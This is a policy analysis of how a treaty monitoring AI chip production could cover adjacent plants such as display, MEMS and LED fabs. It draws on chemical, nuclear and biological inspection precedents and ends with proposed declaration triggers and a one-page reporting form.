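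The number of industry inspections has fallen over the same period. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. By 2024 the number had risen to 200, including the 137 at OCPFs. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 states in 2025, 130 of them at OCPFs.

At that rate, visiting every inspectable OCPF once would take about 34 years, compared with 25 years at the pace planned for 2015. Repeat visits make the actual time to cover them all longer.

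The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 it warned that it might not complete the 2026 plan because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. Money has since become a more urgent problem. In November, Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid its contributions. The immediate threat was to work in Syria, but industry visits depend on the same budget. Drafters of a chip-monitoring treaty should assume that visits will sometimes fall well below the planned number, perhaps because of a dispute unrelated to the plants.

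By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections of all four kinds in more than 80 states. The 500th inspection in China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, took place in 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. So China has received roughly a tenth of all industry inspections and has accepted foreign inspectors in ordinary civilian plants for many years.

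### What inspectors have found

Public OPCW reports describe no case in which inspectors on a routine visit to an OCPF found chemical weapons being made. Individual inspection reports are confidential, so minor breaches may have gone unpublished, but the discovery of a weapons plant would be hard to keep secret.

Most of the problems inspectors find are incomplete declarations. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", meaning unresolved doubts that the Director-General would have to take up with a government. Eleven of the 200 industry inspections left issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. The OPCW doesn't break these figures down by the four classes of plant.

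In 2024, errors in declarations led inspectors to visit three sites that weren't subject to inspection, about 2% of the 137 OCPF visits. These errors wasted inspectors' time but were otherwise harmless, since the sites had reported too much. The dangerous error is failing to declare a site that should be listed, and visits to listed sites will hardly ever reveal that. OCPF visits therefore check whether declarations are correct but do little to check whether they are complete.

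If the 137 sites had been a simple random sample, and if every visit would have exposed a misused plant, a year with no breaches found would still be compatible with misuse at about 2% of all sites, or nearly 100 plants. Many years of clean visits lower that figure considerably, but a visit might miss something. The Indian National Authority tells its escort officers that an OCPF inspection is usually "in the nature of a site tour". Inspectors also rarely take chemical samples. They did so at six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022.

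The clean record may also mean that the visits deter violations. A government that expects inspectors at its pesticide plants has a reason to put a weapons programme somewhere else. This is useful if it forces the government to build a new plant that others might notice. The deterrent effect is nearly impossible to measure, because inspection reports would look the same for a deterred violator and an honest state.

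Syria is the best-documented case of a member that hid a weapons programme. It joined in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything it had declared, more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. But its declaration was incomplete, and Syria amended it 20 times under questioning from a special OPCW team. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a weapons production plant, four research sites and activities involving six more agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the team had raised were still unresolved.

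More emerged after the Assad government fell that December. By March 2026 the OPCW believed that over 100 locations might have been involved in the programme. Its teams had visited 20 of them, interviewed experts who had worked on the weapons and collected about 6,000 documents. They had concluded that at least two of the locations might need to be declared. These discoveries came from years of questions about gaps in the declaration and, later, from access that only a new government would grant. The OPCW attributes none of them to routine industry visits.

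Inspectors may be unable to resolve even a positive laboratory result without the state's cooperation. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian military research centre where they had special rights of access. When they returned in November 2024, they still received no technical information that would let them close the matter. Yet no member has ever used the Convention's strongest tool, a challenge inspection.

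Syria's programme was largely in military and research sites that OCPF visits were never meant to cover, so the case doesn't prove that such visits are useless. But it does show a limit of using the same method in a chip-monitoring treaty. Random visits to display and MEMS plants could make it risky to hide a chip line there, but they would do very little to find one in a military compound.

### Does the comparison with chip plants hold?

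The argument for including OCPFs is that many could make weapons with their existing equipment. A site making 10,000 tonnes of organic chemicals a year produces the weight of Syria's declared chemical weapons stock in about seven weeks. Nerve agents are much harder to make than most industrial chemicals, and a large single-product site may be unable to make them. But a multipurpose plant might be able to switch from pesticides to weapons mainly by changing the ingredients, the reaction conditions and the safety equipment.

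Most adjacent plants have no such option. A display or solar plant would need a nearly complete set of new tools to make AI chips. The main argument for OCPF inspections therefore doesn't apply to them, and a treaty that covered them would need to rely on the weaker argument that these plants are good places to hide tools from elsewhere.

The comparison works better for MEMS plants that also make ordinary silicon circuits. Like a phosphorus pesticide plant, they lack only part of the process, though the lithography scanner they lack is much harder to obtain than anything a pesticide plant would need. The comparison also partly fits packaging, since some display lines could do the coarser packaging work with their own tools.

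Under either treaty, a legitimate plant could disguise forbidden work. Deliveries of toxic ingredients, waste treatment and workers in protective suits look normal at a chemical site, much as the surroundings of a hidden chip line would look normal at a display plant. Iraq's use of a pesticide company's name shows how a violator can exploit this. On this point, the precedent supports including display plants in a chip treaty.

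The difference in equipment would help chip inspectors. In a chemical plant, the same reactor can make permitted or forbidden chemicals, and five days' notice is enough time to drain and wash it, though traces can remain in the seals or the waste. An advanced lithography scanner weighs many tonnes and takes weeks to install and adjust. A state given the same notice could hardly remove a whole chip line, although it might refuse access to a room or misdescribe it. Inspectors could learn a good deal just by establishing which machines were on the site, so a short visit might reveal more in a display plant than in a chemical plant.

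A breach would be harder to define under a chip treaty. An OCPF inspector checks that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent. There is almost no legitimate reason for them to be there, and a laboratory can identify them. A MEMS plant, however, may have legal reasons to make logic circuits. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, even a 28-nanometre line wouldn't be a breach by itself, since it might be making chips the treaty allows. Inspectors who found one would have to ask what it was for, unless the treaty banned undeclared lines of that kind. That rule would be much closer to the Schedule 1 test, and drafters should probably prefer it.

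Small-scale production is a bigger gap in the chemical system than it would be for chips. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that, according to their investigations, someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists have been able to make in laboratories since the 1990s. Inspecting 200-tonne plants would not prevent production on that scale. Nobody can make AI chips in an ordinary laboratory, so someone violating a chip treaty is more likely to need a large building and might want to use an existing one.

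The chemical industry also buys its reactors and ingredients from many suppliers, whereas only a few companies make advanced chip tools. States struggle to track even the scheduled chemicals. The OPCW's latest figures include 807 transfers between members that were large enough to declare individually. Of these, 567 showed discrepancies, which typically means that the exporter's report and the importer's didn't match. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, but if 70% of the records disagree, they can't reliably show that nothing is missing, and visits to plants have to make up for that. If a chip treaty could account for nearly every advanced scanner, it would have less need for a fourth class of its own.

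The Convention's procedures would transfer to chips more easily than its reasons for covering so many plants. Brief declarations in broad ranges would suit display makers as well as they suit chemical companies. The lower threshold for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine could be matched by a stricter rule for plants that process round silicon wafers. Output wouldn't work as the basic test, because square metres of glass or megawatts of solar cells are almost no guide to whether a plant could make chips. The delayed start is also worth copying. States could exchange lists for three years before any visits, giving the inspectorate time to find out which kinds of plant are worth visiting. As in the Convention, visits should then begin unless the members decide otherwise.

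## How have nuclear and biological agreements dealt with supporting industries?

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers most of the chemical industry. Nuclear negotiators in the 1990s instead listed fifteen kinds of manufacturing. Biological negotiators tried to select sites by what they could do, but their talks collapsed in 2001. Either approach would give a chip-monitoring treaty a shorter list of plants than the chemical model would.

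### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been developing several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also built an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, and Iraqi workshops had made many of the parts.

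Iraq's accounts of its reactor fuel had been broadly correct, but its declaration was badly incomplete. The existing agreements tracked nuclear material, so inspectors had no reason to visit a workshop that made enrichment equipment but held no uranium. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) starts its history of the reforms in 1991. The IAEA could make some of the changes under its existing powers but needed new legal authority for the rest. Its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The protocol is voluntary (Mayhew, 2023), and 144 states had one in force at the end of 2025.

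### Fifteen kinds of manufacturing

The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the Model Additional Protocol. Article 2 requires a state to describe every building on each nuclear site and its use, and to supply a map. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to account for the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The state must also report its uranium mines, its ten-year nuclear plans and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. Every quarter it reports exports of listed nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them.

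Annex I extends these duties to industry. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains the annex's fifteen entries. Seven cover equipment for enriching uranium, such as gas centrifuges and laser systems. Four cover reactor supplies: zirconium tubes, heavy water, very pure graphite and control rods. The rest cover equipment for handling used fuel or other dangerous nuclear material, including hot cells, which are shielded rooms for remote-controlled work.

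The definitions are narrow. Graphite counts if its impurities are below the equivalent of 5 parts per million of boron and its density is above 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre. A hot cell counts if its volume is at least 6 cubic metres and its shielding is equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete. A company that makes only the windows or robot arms for hot cells does not have to report anything.

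Whether a country must declare a factory does not depend on who buys its products. In the guidelines' sample form, an imaginary country called Ruritania has to declare a company that makes about 600 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year, even though the company sells all but 10 tonnes of it for non-nuclear uses.

The paperwork for each factory looks light. The state gives a name and address, a short description of the product, and the approximate capacity or output, and updates these every May. The first industrial declaration of Ruritania, a fictional country, has four entries, one of them voluntary. A country with a large nuclear industry would have many more, but some real countries also have little to report. Australia, the first to ratify a protocol, has one research reactor. *National Safeguards System*, from the country's safeguards office (ASNO), lists equipment including 14 control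 rods and less than 50 kilograms of zirconium tubes.

A state doesn't have to declare factories that could make a listed item but don't. For example, it doesn't have to declare an engineering firm that has the machines and staff to produce centrifuge rotors but makes only aircraft parts.

Annex I covers companies that make specialised nuclear equipment, but not companies whose buildings might hide it. The closest chip equivalents to the covered companies would be ASML and other toolmakers. Display and MEMS plants are more like the companies Annex I leaves out, so the nuclear precedent, taken literally, counts against declaring them.

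The difference has a practical reason, however. A small centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building, and no inspectorate could list every such building. Large cleanrooms are much rarer, so a treaty could at least try to list them.

The IAEA derived Annex I from its "physical model", a description of every step that could lead from uranium ore to bomb material. Drafters of a chip treaty could do the same for wafers, masks, memory and packaging. They would also need a quick way to update the list, since chipmaking methods change every few years. The IAEA's board can amend the annex on the advice of an expert group, and the amendment takes effect four months later without ratification by each state. The guidelines also provide for voluntary reporting of some unlisted materials, including tritium and beryllium.

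### Visits that answer a question

The protocol bars the IAEA from checking these declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Its inspectors instead have "complementary access", under conditions that depend on where a factory is.

Inspectors can check any building on a nuclear site for undeclared nuclear activity, even without a specific suspicion. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. They can visit an Annex I factory elsewhere only to resolve a question about the state's declarations or an inconsistency in them. They must give 24 hours' notice and written reasons, and the state normally gets a chance to explain before they ask to visit.

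At the factory, inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records. The state can insist on managed access, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. If the state can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

Declarations help inspectors form these questions. In Ruritania, one workshop can make about 200 centrifuges a year and reports making 20. If inspectors learned that it had bought enough special steel for 200, they would have a good reason to visit. A chip inspectorate could work similarly. Suppose a MEMS company declares a line for 200-millimetre wafers, and an exporting state then reports selling the company an etcher for 300-millimetre wafers. Inspectors would know what to ask before they arrived, which they rarely do on a random visit.

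The IAEA can also request access to places that a state has never declared, to take environmental samples. In 2019 and 2020 it used complementary access at three such places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. This is good evidence that access prompted by a question can expose something a state left out of its declaration. But inspectors needed a lead to know where to go (Israel's prime minister had publicly named one of the three places in 2018), and they were helped by uranium's lasting traces, while a chip line that has moved out leaves nothing so distinctive.

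The discovery didn't settle the matter either, and the outstanding issues in Iran were still unresolved in 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Establishing completeness takes a long time even in cooperative countries. According to the same statement, the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states. It is still evaluating another 63 that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, even though it made nearly 3,000 field verifications of all kinds in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

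Nuclear inspectors make their random visits to places that hold nuclear material. Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, reports in *IAEA Statements of Conclusions and Other Inspection Findings for Australia* that the IAEA makes one or two of these visits a year to the country's reactor, with three hours' notice. Under a chip treaty, the equivalent of that reactor would be a declared AI chip fab rather than a display plant.

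The protocol is a weaker precedent for China and America, the two countries that matter most to a chip treaty. The IAEA's board asked states without nuclear weapons to accept the whole model protocol but let each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures to accept. The UK government (2018), for example, agreed to declare Annex I factories only where their work is linked to the fuel cycle of a country without nuclear weapons. China's protocol has been in force since 2002 and America's since 2009, but neither country had to accept the model as a check on its own weapons programme. A chip treaty would need both to accept industrial declarations as a check on their own activities.

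### A biological list based on capability

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Its members began negotiating one in 1995, under a mandate for measures that would apply to "all relevant facilities and activities" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). That category was enormous because equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

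The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text in March 2001. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, analysed it clause by clause and strongly supported it. States would have declared these activities and sites every year:

- national programmes of defence against biological weapons, above a minimum size
- laboratories with maximum containment, the level for the most dangerous germs
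- high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres that had also made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified a germ or toxin on the treaty's list
- containment laboratories for plant diseases, again above 100 square metres
- sites that did certain kinds of work with listed germs and toxins, such as producing them with specified equipment or turning them into aerosols
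- plants that made vaccines, micro-organisms or biological pest-control agents in specified circumstances.

Several of these triggers combine what a site can do with what it has done, so a large high-containment laboratory that only diagnosed diseases might not have qualified under the third. This combination kept the list short, but a violator could also see how to stay off it, for instance by building a laboratory of 95 square metres.

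Under Tóth's text, certain plants that used microbes to make products for public sale would have supplied only general information. States would have decided at the first review conference whether to open these plants to random visits, much as chemical negotiators postponed visits to their broadest class of plant.

The new inspectorate could have made up to 120 visits a year, of which 60 to 90 would normally have been "randomly-selected transparency visits". States that declared more sites would have been more likely to be visited, but no state would have received more than seven random visits a year. Every state with declared sites would have received at least two in five years, and no site more than three. The annual cap would mainly have protected large countries, since a state with 500 declared sites would have waited at least 71 years for random visits to reach them all.

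These visits were meant to check that a declaration matched the site, and the host government would have decided how much the inspectors saw. The text was even weaker on undeclared sites. If the inspectorate's head believed that a state had left one out, he could have asked for a declaration, but the state could have chosen which clarification procedure to follow. A full investigation of a suspect site would have needed a majority vote of the executive council. More usefully, a state whose annual declaration was more than six months late would have lost access to other states' declarations.

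### The American objections, and how far they apply to chips

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected Tóth's text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The State Department's Office of International Information Programs published his speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley's main objection was that nobody could make a useful list of relevant sites. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. The protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and thought it would deter nobody. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat, because those countries had the most biotechnology.

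Pearson and his co-authors had already argued the opposite, that the triggers picked out the most relevant sites and dropped those that hardly mattered. Other supporters added that inspectors didn't need to see everything, since a government considering a weapons programme would have to worry that some part of it might be discovered. Mahley was more convincing on finding a hidden programme, because a government could use one of the many sites the triggers didn't cover. His opponents had a reasonable case that the visits would make declared sites riskier to misuse.

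Mahley said that the chemical model worked because the plants making weapons ingredients were few and recognisable, and inspectors could visit each one regularly. That fairly describes the plants handling the most dangerous listed chemicals, but not the Convention's broadest class of plants, which inspectors had begun visiting the year before, choosing them partly at random.

Mahley's objection about numbers is much weaker for chips. A display plant costs billions of dollars, stays in one place and is visible in satellite images, so it meets both of his conditions. Small compound-semiconductor and MEMS lines are harder to count, and a treaty that tried to include every university cleanroom would soon face the same objection. His complaint about visiting the wrong countries is also weaker, because many of the visits would be in China, one of the two countries a chip treaty would mainly exist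 to check.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty for chips. Mahley argued that a plant's capacity can reveal its market and profits, and its equipment layout can reveal how it achieves high output. Inspectors looking for a hidden chip line would need to see much of a plant's equipment. He also feared that a company that used its right to conceal things from inspectors would look guilty, and that rivals might exploit the suspicion. NTI describes the negotiators' task as designing inspections intrusive enough to create confidence but acceptable to drug and biotechnology companies. Several of Mahley's other reasons were specific to the biological talks. He wanted to protect America's biodefence programme, the largest described in the talks, and to resist some countries' demands to end separate export controls.

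In the biological weapons talks, some delegations wanted export controls lifted between members as part of the deal, and the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, refused to give up an existing tool for a new one. Export controls could cause the same dispute in chip talks, because a treaty would require China to open its factories while American controls restricted what those factories could buy.

The American rejection ended the talks, but they might have failed anyway. Speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal. Two weeks before the rejection, at the House of Representatives hearing where Mahley testified on *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former American ambassador James Leonard argued that completing even an imperfect protocol would make the United States safer. Yet the Acronym Institute reports that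 China had been perhaps the text's sharpest critic, unhappy with the declaration triggers, the clarification visits and the procedure for approving investigations. Rissanen's *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (2001) reports that China and India joined a statement by the non-aligned countries after the rejection but did not comment individually. Verification was back on the agenda 24 years later, in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

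### What should go on the list?

The three agreements suggest three ways to decide which plants a chip treaty covers.

| | Whole industry | Named activities and equipment | Sites by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Broadest class in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Annex I of the Additional Protocol | Biological protocol of 2001 (never adopted) |
| Main test | Tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals | Making any of 15 kinds of product | Containment level, floor area and type of work |
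| Routine visits | Partly random | None, unless the factory is on a nuclear site | Random, 60 to 90 a year |
| Easiest way to stay off the list | Produce less than the threshold | Use a method or product not on the list | Build just below the threshold |
| Chip equivalent | Every display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plant | Makers of scanners and other advanced chip tools | Plants with certain wafers, tools or cleanrooms |

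An advantage of listing whole industries is that outsiders can check the list. Market analysts know where the large display plants are, so they would notice if one were missing. But the list would include solar module assembly, which is nearly useless to a violator, and would treat a simple MEMS line the same as one that also makes silicon circuits.

A list of named activities would be short and would cover toolmakers, the companies that matter most to a hidden chip production line. But it would miss the plant where the tools end up, unless the treaty also required the owners of certain tools to declare them.

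Capability is the best criterion for deciding which adjacent plants to cover, because a plant's industry is a poor guide to how useful it would be for making chips. A test based on lithography alone would pick out the right MEMS plants but miss display plants, so the treaty would need a separate test for large cleanrooms. But outsiders often can't see what is inside a plant. If a MEMS plant were missing from the list, other states might not know whether it fell below the threshold or its government had hidden it.

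Negotiators can settle access separately from declarations. They could require adjacent plants to file declarations but, as in the Additional Protocol, allow visits only when inspectors have a question to resolve. This would cost less than random visits and expose fewer trade secrets, and China might find it easier to accept. It would work well if exporters reported their tool sales reliably, because most of the questions would come from those reports. Otherwise, inspectors might go years without a reason to visit, and a government that wanted to hide a chip line in a declared plant would have little reason to fear an inspection.

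## Which plants should have to be declared, and what should they report?

A treaty that covers adjacent plants needs a trigger, a test for whether a state must declare a plant. Drafters could base the trigger on the plant's industry, its building, its equipment, or an event such as construction or the sale of tools.

A trigger can require the legitimate plant around a hidden line to be declared, even though no trigger will make a violator declare the line itself. Inspectors can then visit the plant, and leaving it off the list is a breach. The threat of a breach deters omission only if outsiders can tell that the plant belonged on the list. A trigger that relies on facts known only to the owner is therefore weak, even if it describes the riskiest plants very accurately.

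### By industry

The simplest rule would require states to declare every plant that makes displays, solar cells, compound semiconductors or MEMS. Outsiders could check much of the list, but it would include harmless plants such as solar module workshops.

The rule would also miss some useful plants. A plant that makes ordinary silicon power transistors has most of a logic fab's tools but belongs to none of the four industries. Worse, a display plant would drop off the list when it stopped making displays, which is when its cleanroom becomes available for other uses. For example, the plant Innolux sold to TSMC would have dropped off at about the time inspectors should have started asking about it.

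### By building

A building trigger would cover any site with a large enough and clean enough room. The smallest workable logic line might have 100 to 150 machines. If each takes up 20 square metres, including aisles and service space, the line needs 2,000 to 3,000 square metres, so 2,000 would be a reasonable threshold. It should apply to the total cleanroom area of a site, because otherwise a company could avoid declaring a large cleanroom by dividing it into several small ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for data centres, forbidding states to split up a cluster of chips to avoid declaring it.

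Air quality is harder to use. ISO class 6 allows about 35,000 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, and an inspector can check this quickly with a particle counter. But a room can pass when it is empty and fail when people are working, so the treaty would have to specify which condition counts. A violator could also run a dirtier room and rely on sealed pods to keep the wafers clean.

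A class 6 threshold would leave out most solar plants but include many drug factories and satellite workshops. Drafters could exclude most of these factories and workshops by adding a second condition, a piped supply of silane. Chipmakers use this gas to deposit silicon films, while drug companies have little use for it. Silane ignites in air, so plants usually store it outdoors, where a visitor can see it.

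With both conditions, the building trigger would cover display plants and larger MEMS plants but miss small MEMS lines. It would also cover emptied plants if the rule counts disused cleanrooms and gas pipes. Outsiders can measure a roof from a satellite image but can't see how much of the space under it is cleanroom, so they could be confident about the largest sites but would have to guess about those near the threshold.

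### By equipment

Export-control lists already contain legal definitions of chip-making tools. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) covers scanners that process wafers with light of a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes all EUV machines. For other scanners, it calculates the finest pattern the machine can print:

resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

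The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. K describes how fine a pattern the chipmaker can print with given optics. The law fixes K at 0.35 in one entry on the list and 0.25 in another, and both entries set the limit at 45 nanometres. The table applies both K values to typical scanners.

| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Resolution at K = 0.35 | Resolution at K = 0.25 |
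|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, common in MEMS | 365 | 0.65 | 197 nm | 140 nm |
| Older deep ultraviolet | 248 | 0.80 | 109 nm | 78 nm |
| Dry 193 nm | 193 | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |

A chip-monitoring treaty should use a K factor of 0.25 when calculating a scanner's resolution, because the 45-nanometre limit then separates immersion scanners from dry ones almost perfectly. With a K factor of 0.35, immersion scanners fall outside the limit, although chipmakers use them for 28-nanometre chips and finer ones.

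It should leave out the same European entry's requirement that the scanner be able to align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres. Some older immersion scanners are slightly less accurate but can still make chips that the draft treaty counts as advanced. Export officials may reasonably ignore machines that foreign buyers already own in large numbers, but treaty inspectors can't, because a hidden production line could use any of them.

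This test would hardly ever flag a plant that does only the four industries' work, since that work doesn't need immersion scanners. Scher and colleagues set their threshold for data centres at 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, partly because nobody would cross it by accident. An immersion scanner costs far more, at tens of millions of dollars.

The scanner test would also miss nearly every plant that could provide cover, so the equipment trigger needs a second part. It could cover any site that has all five main kinds of tool for round silicon wafers of 200 millimetres or more: lithography, etching, deposition, ion implantation and polishing. MEMS plants that also make circuits normally have all five, while those that don't often lack at least one. The rule would also cover older fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. Most of these are harmless, but they are closer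 to making AI chips than any display or solar plant is. A company could avoid the rule by sending wafers to another site for one of the steps, so the rule should count tools in the same area together if they have the same owner.

Drafters shouldn't copy a whole export-control list. The European Commission's list includes the reactors that grow crystal layers for compound semiconductors, so copying it would cover most LED makers because of a machine that an ordinary logic process doesn't use. Its definition of an advanced etcher is more useful. The machine must have a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. Few MEMS plants would need all of that. But an inspector can't count the zones from outside the machine, so they would have to read the model number and trust the manufacturer's specification.

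The lists also change quickly. *Check your material master* (2026), by the trade-software company AEB, reports that a new EU list took effect on 20 November 2026. Its additions include equipment for depositing molybdenum and for cleaning single wafers. A treaty that copied the 2025 text would already be out of date, while one that referred to the EU list "as amended" would let the EU change China's obligations. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) adds that some of the 2025 changes dealt with risks on which the international export-control groups couldn't agree unanimously. The technical definitions are a good starting point, but the treaty's members would have to maintain their own list.

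A plant's equipment is the most accurate basis for deciding whether it must be declared, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. Before a visit, inspectors would depend on toolmakers' sales records.

### By event

An event trigger would require a report when a company starts building a large cleanroom, closes or sells a plant, switches to a different substrate, or buys or sells certain tools. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly recommends watching industrial development for new chip fabs. Extending this to all large cleanrooms would cover the buildings that a violator might convert.

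Under the draft treaty, monitoring ends when a fab closes, but with an event trigger the closure would start a file on the building. Event reports could also fill another gap in the draft, which does not restrict members from selling each other equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips.

Under an event trigger, a plant that existed before the treaty and never changes would never report. Companies also replace tools often, so a rule covering every purchase would send the inspectorate too many notices about pumps and furnaces. The trigger should cover only wafer scanners, complete tool sets and large cleanrooms. Outsiders can see new construction in satellite images, but they can't detect a conversion inside an existing building unless deliveries or unusual power use reveal it.

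### Five invented plants

The five plants below are imaginary but realistic.

- **Display plant.** It has 80,000 square metres of class 5 cleanroom, processes large glass sheets, and changed nothing last year.
- **Small MEMS plant.** It has 1,500 square metres of class 5 cleanroom and a complete set of tools for 200-millimetre silicon wafers, including a circuit line. It bought a used scanner last year.
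- **LED maker.** It has 6,000 square metres of class 6 cleanroom, where it grows crystals on 150-millimetre sapphire wafers. Nothing changed last year.
- **Solar module workshop.** It solders and seals finished cells in a 30,000-square-metre hall with no cleanroom.
- **Emptied display plant.** Its owner removed the tools and sold the building last year. The new owner describes it as a warehouse, but 20,000 square metres of cleanroom and the gas pipes are still in place.

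| Plant | Worth declaring? | Industry | Building | Equipment | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Small MEMS plant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LED maker | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Solar module workshop | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emptied display plant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The industry trigger does worst. It includes the solar workshop and misses the emptied plant, the one inspectors would most want to know about. The equipment trigger correctly includes the small MEMS plant but misses both display buildings. If states had to declare any plant that met either the building or the equipment trigger, they would declare all three plants worth declaring, plus the LED maker.

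The table shows why the treaty would need both a building test and an equipment test. But its five plants are invented, so it can't show how common each kind is, and a different set would favour a different trigger. A small LED maker, for example, would fall below the area threshold and add no cost.

Declared plants should also have to report certain events, but an event alone should not require a plant to be declared. In the example, the event trigger adds no plant that the other two tests miss. Event reports are useful because they would reach inspectors sooner, whereas a yearly declaration could arrive more than a year after the display plant changed hands.

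### What goes wrong on chemical forms

Chemical companies have been filling in similar forms since the 1990s and still make many mistakes. In a position paper for the OPCW's 2023 review conference, China (2023) listed the items that inspectors most often find wrong:

- the plant's main activities
- production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- the product group codes of ordinary organic chemicals
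- the approximate number of plants on a site that make those chemicals, or that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

All of these except production capacity appear on the short form for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which requires little else. So companies struggle with much of even this very simple form, mostly because its terms are hard to apply.

The term "plant" can be ambiguous. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which India's national authority (NACWC) wrote for the country's chemical companies, defines a plant as a self-contained production facility or area, and a site may contain several. Two reactors that share a control room and a waste tank could be one plant or two. Capacity is a bigger problem. A company whose equipment can make three Schedule 2 chemicals must work out how much of each it could make if it made nothing else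 all year, and the three answers can add up to far more than the equipment could produce in a year.

A single product code can also include chemicals that the rules treat differently. In the OPCW's *Product Group Codes*, code 511 covers both ethylene and vinyl chloride. The exemption for hydrocarbon sites covers ethylene but not vinyl chloride, which contains chlorine.

More guidance hasn't solved the problem. The OPCW's *Section B* (2008), part of an earlier handbook, already had a section on common problems in declaring OCPFs. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) followed revisions in 2013 and 2017 and changed the product codes again. Yet inspectors asked for fuller declarations after more than half of their industry visits in 2024. National governments also write their own explanations. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance for organic chemicals has separate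 annexes for definitions, for examples of chemicals that companies do and don't have to declare, and for the codes.

As a more practical remedy, China compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals in 2018, checked it with the OPCW, and published it the next year as a free download. Each entry gives the chemical's names, registry number, formula, structure, main use and product code, and whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. A company can look up its product instead of interpreting the treaty. China reports that users welcomed the catalogue but gives no error rates from before and after, so it is unclear how much it helped. China also proposed that the OPCW set up its own database.

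A chip inspectorate should publish a catalogue of tools, rather than products, before the first declarations are due. Each entry would give the manufacturer, model, type of tool, largest wafer it accepts and, for scanners, the resolution under the treaty's formula. The list might run to a few thousand models, including old ones, and the manufacturers could supply most of the data. Tools that a plant has modified would still need individual judgement. Some etchers, for example, accept both 200- and 300-millimetre wafers after a change of parts.

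### A one-page form

A plant manager can fill in the form below by counting things or reading labels. The last column gives the answers for the invented MEMS plant.

| Item | What the plant reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name | Site, owner and operator | Example Sensors Ltd (owner and operator) |
| 2. Location | Address, and coordinates of every building with a cleanroom | One building |
| 3. Main product | One or more from a fixed list, which includes "none" | MEMS; silicon circuits |
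| 4. Substrate | Material, shape and largest size | Silicon, round, 200 mm |
| 5. Cleanroom area | Under 2,000; 2,000–10,000; 10,000–50,000; over 50,000 m². Unused area separately, in the same ranges | Under 2,000 m²; none unused |
| 6. Scanners at or below 45 nm (K = 0.25) | Exact number | 0 |
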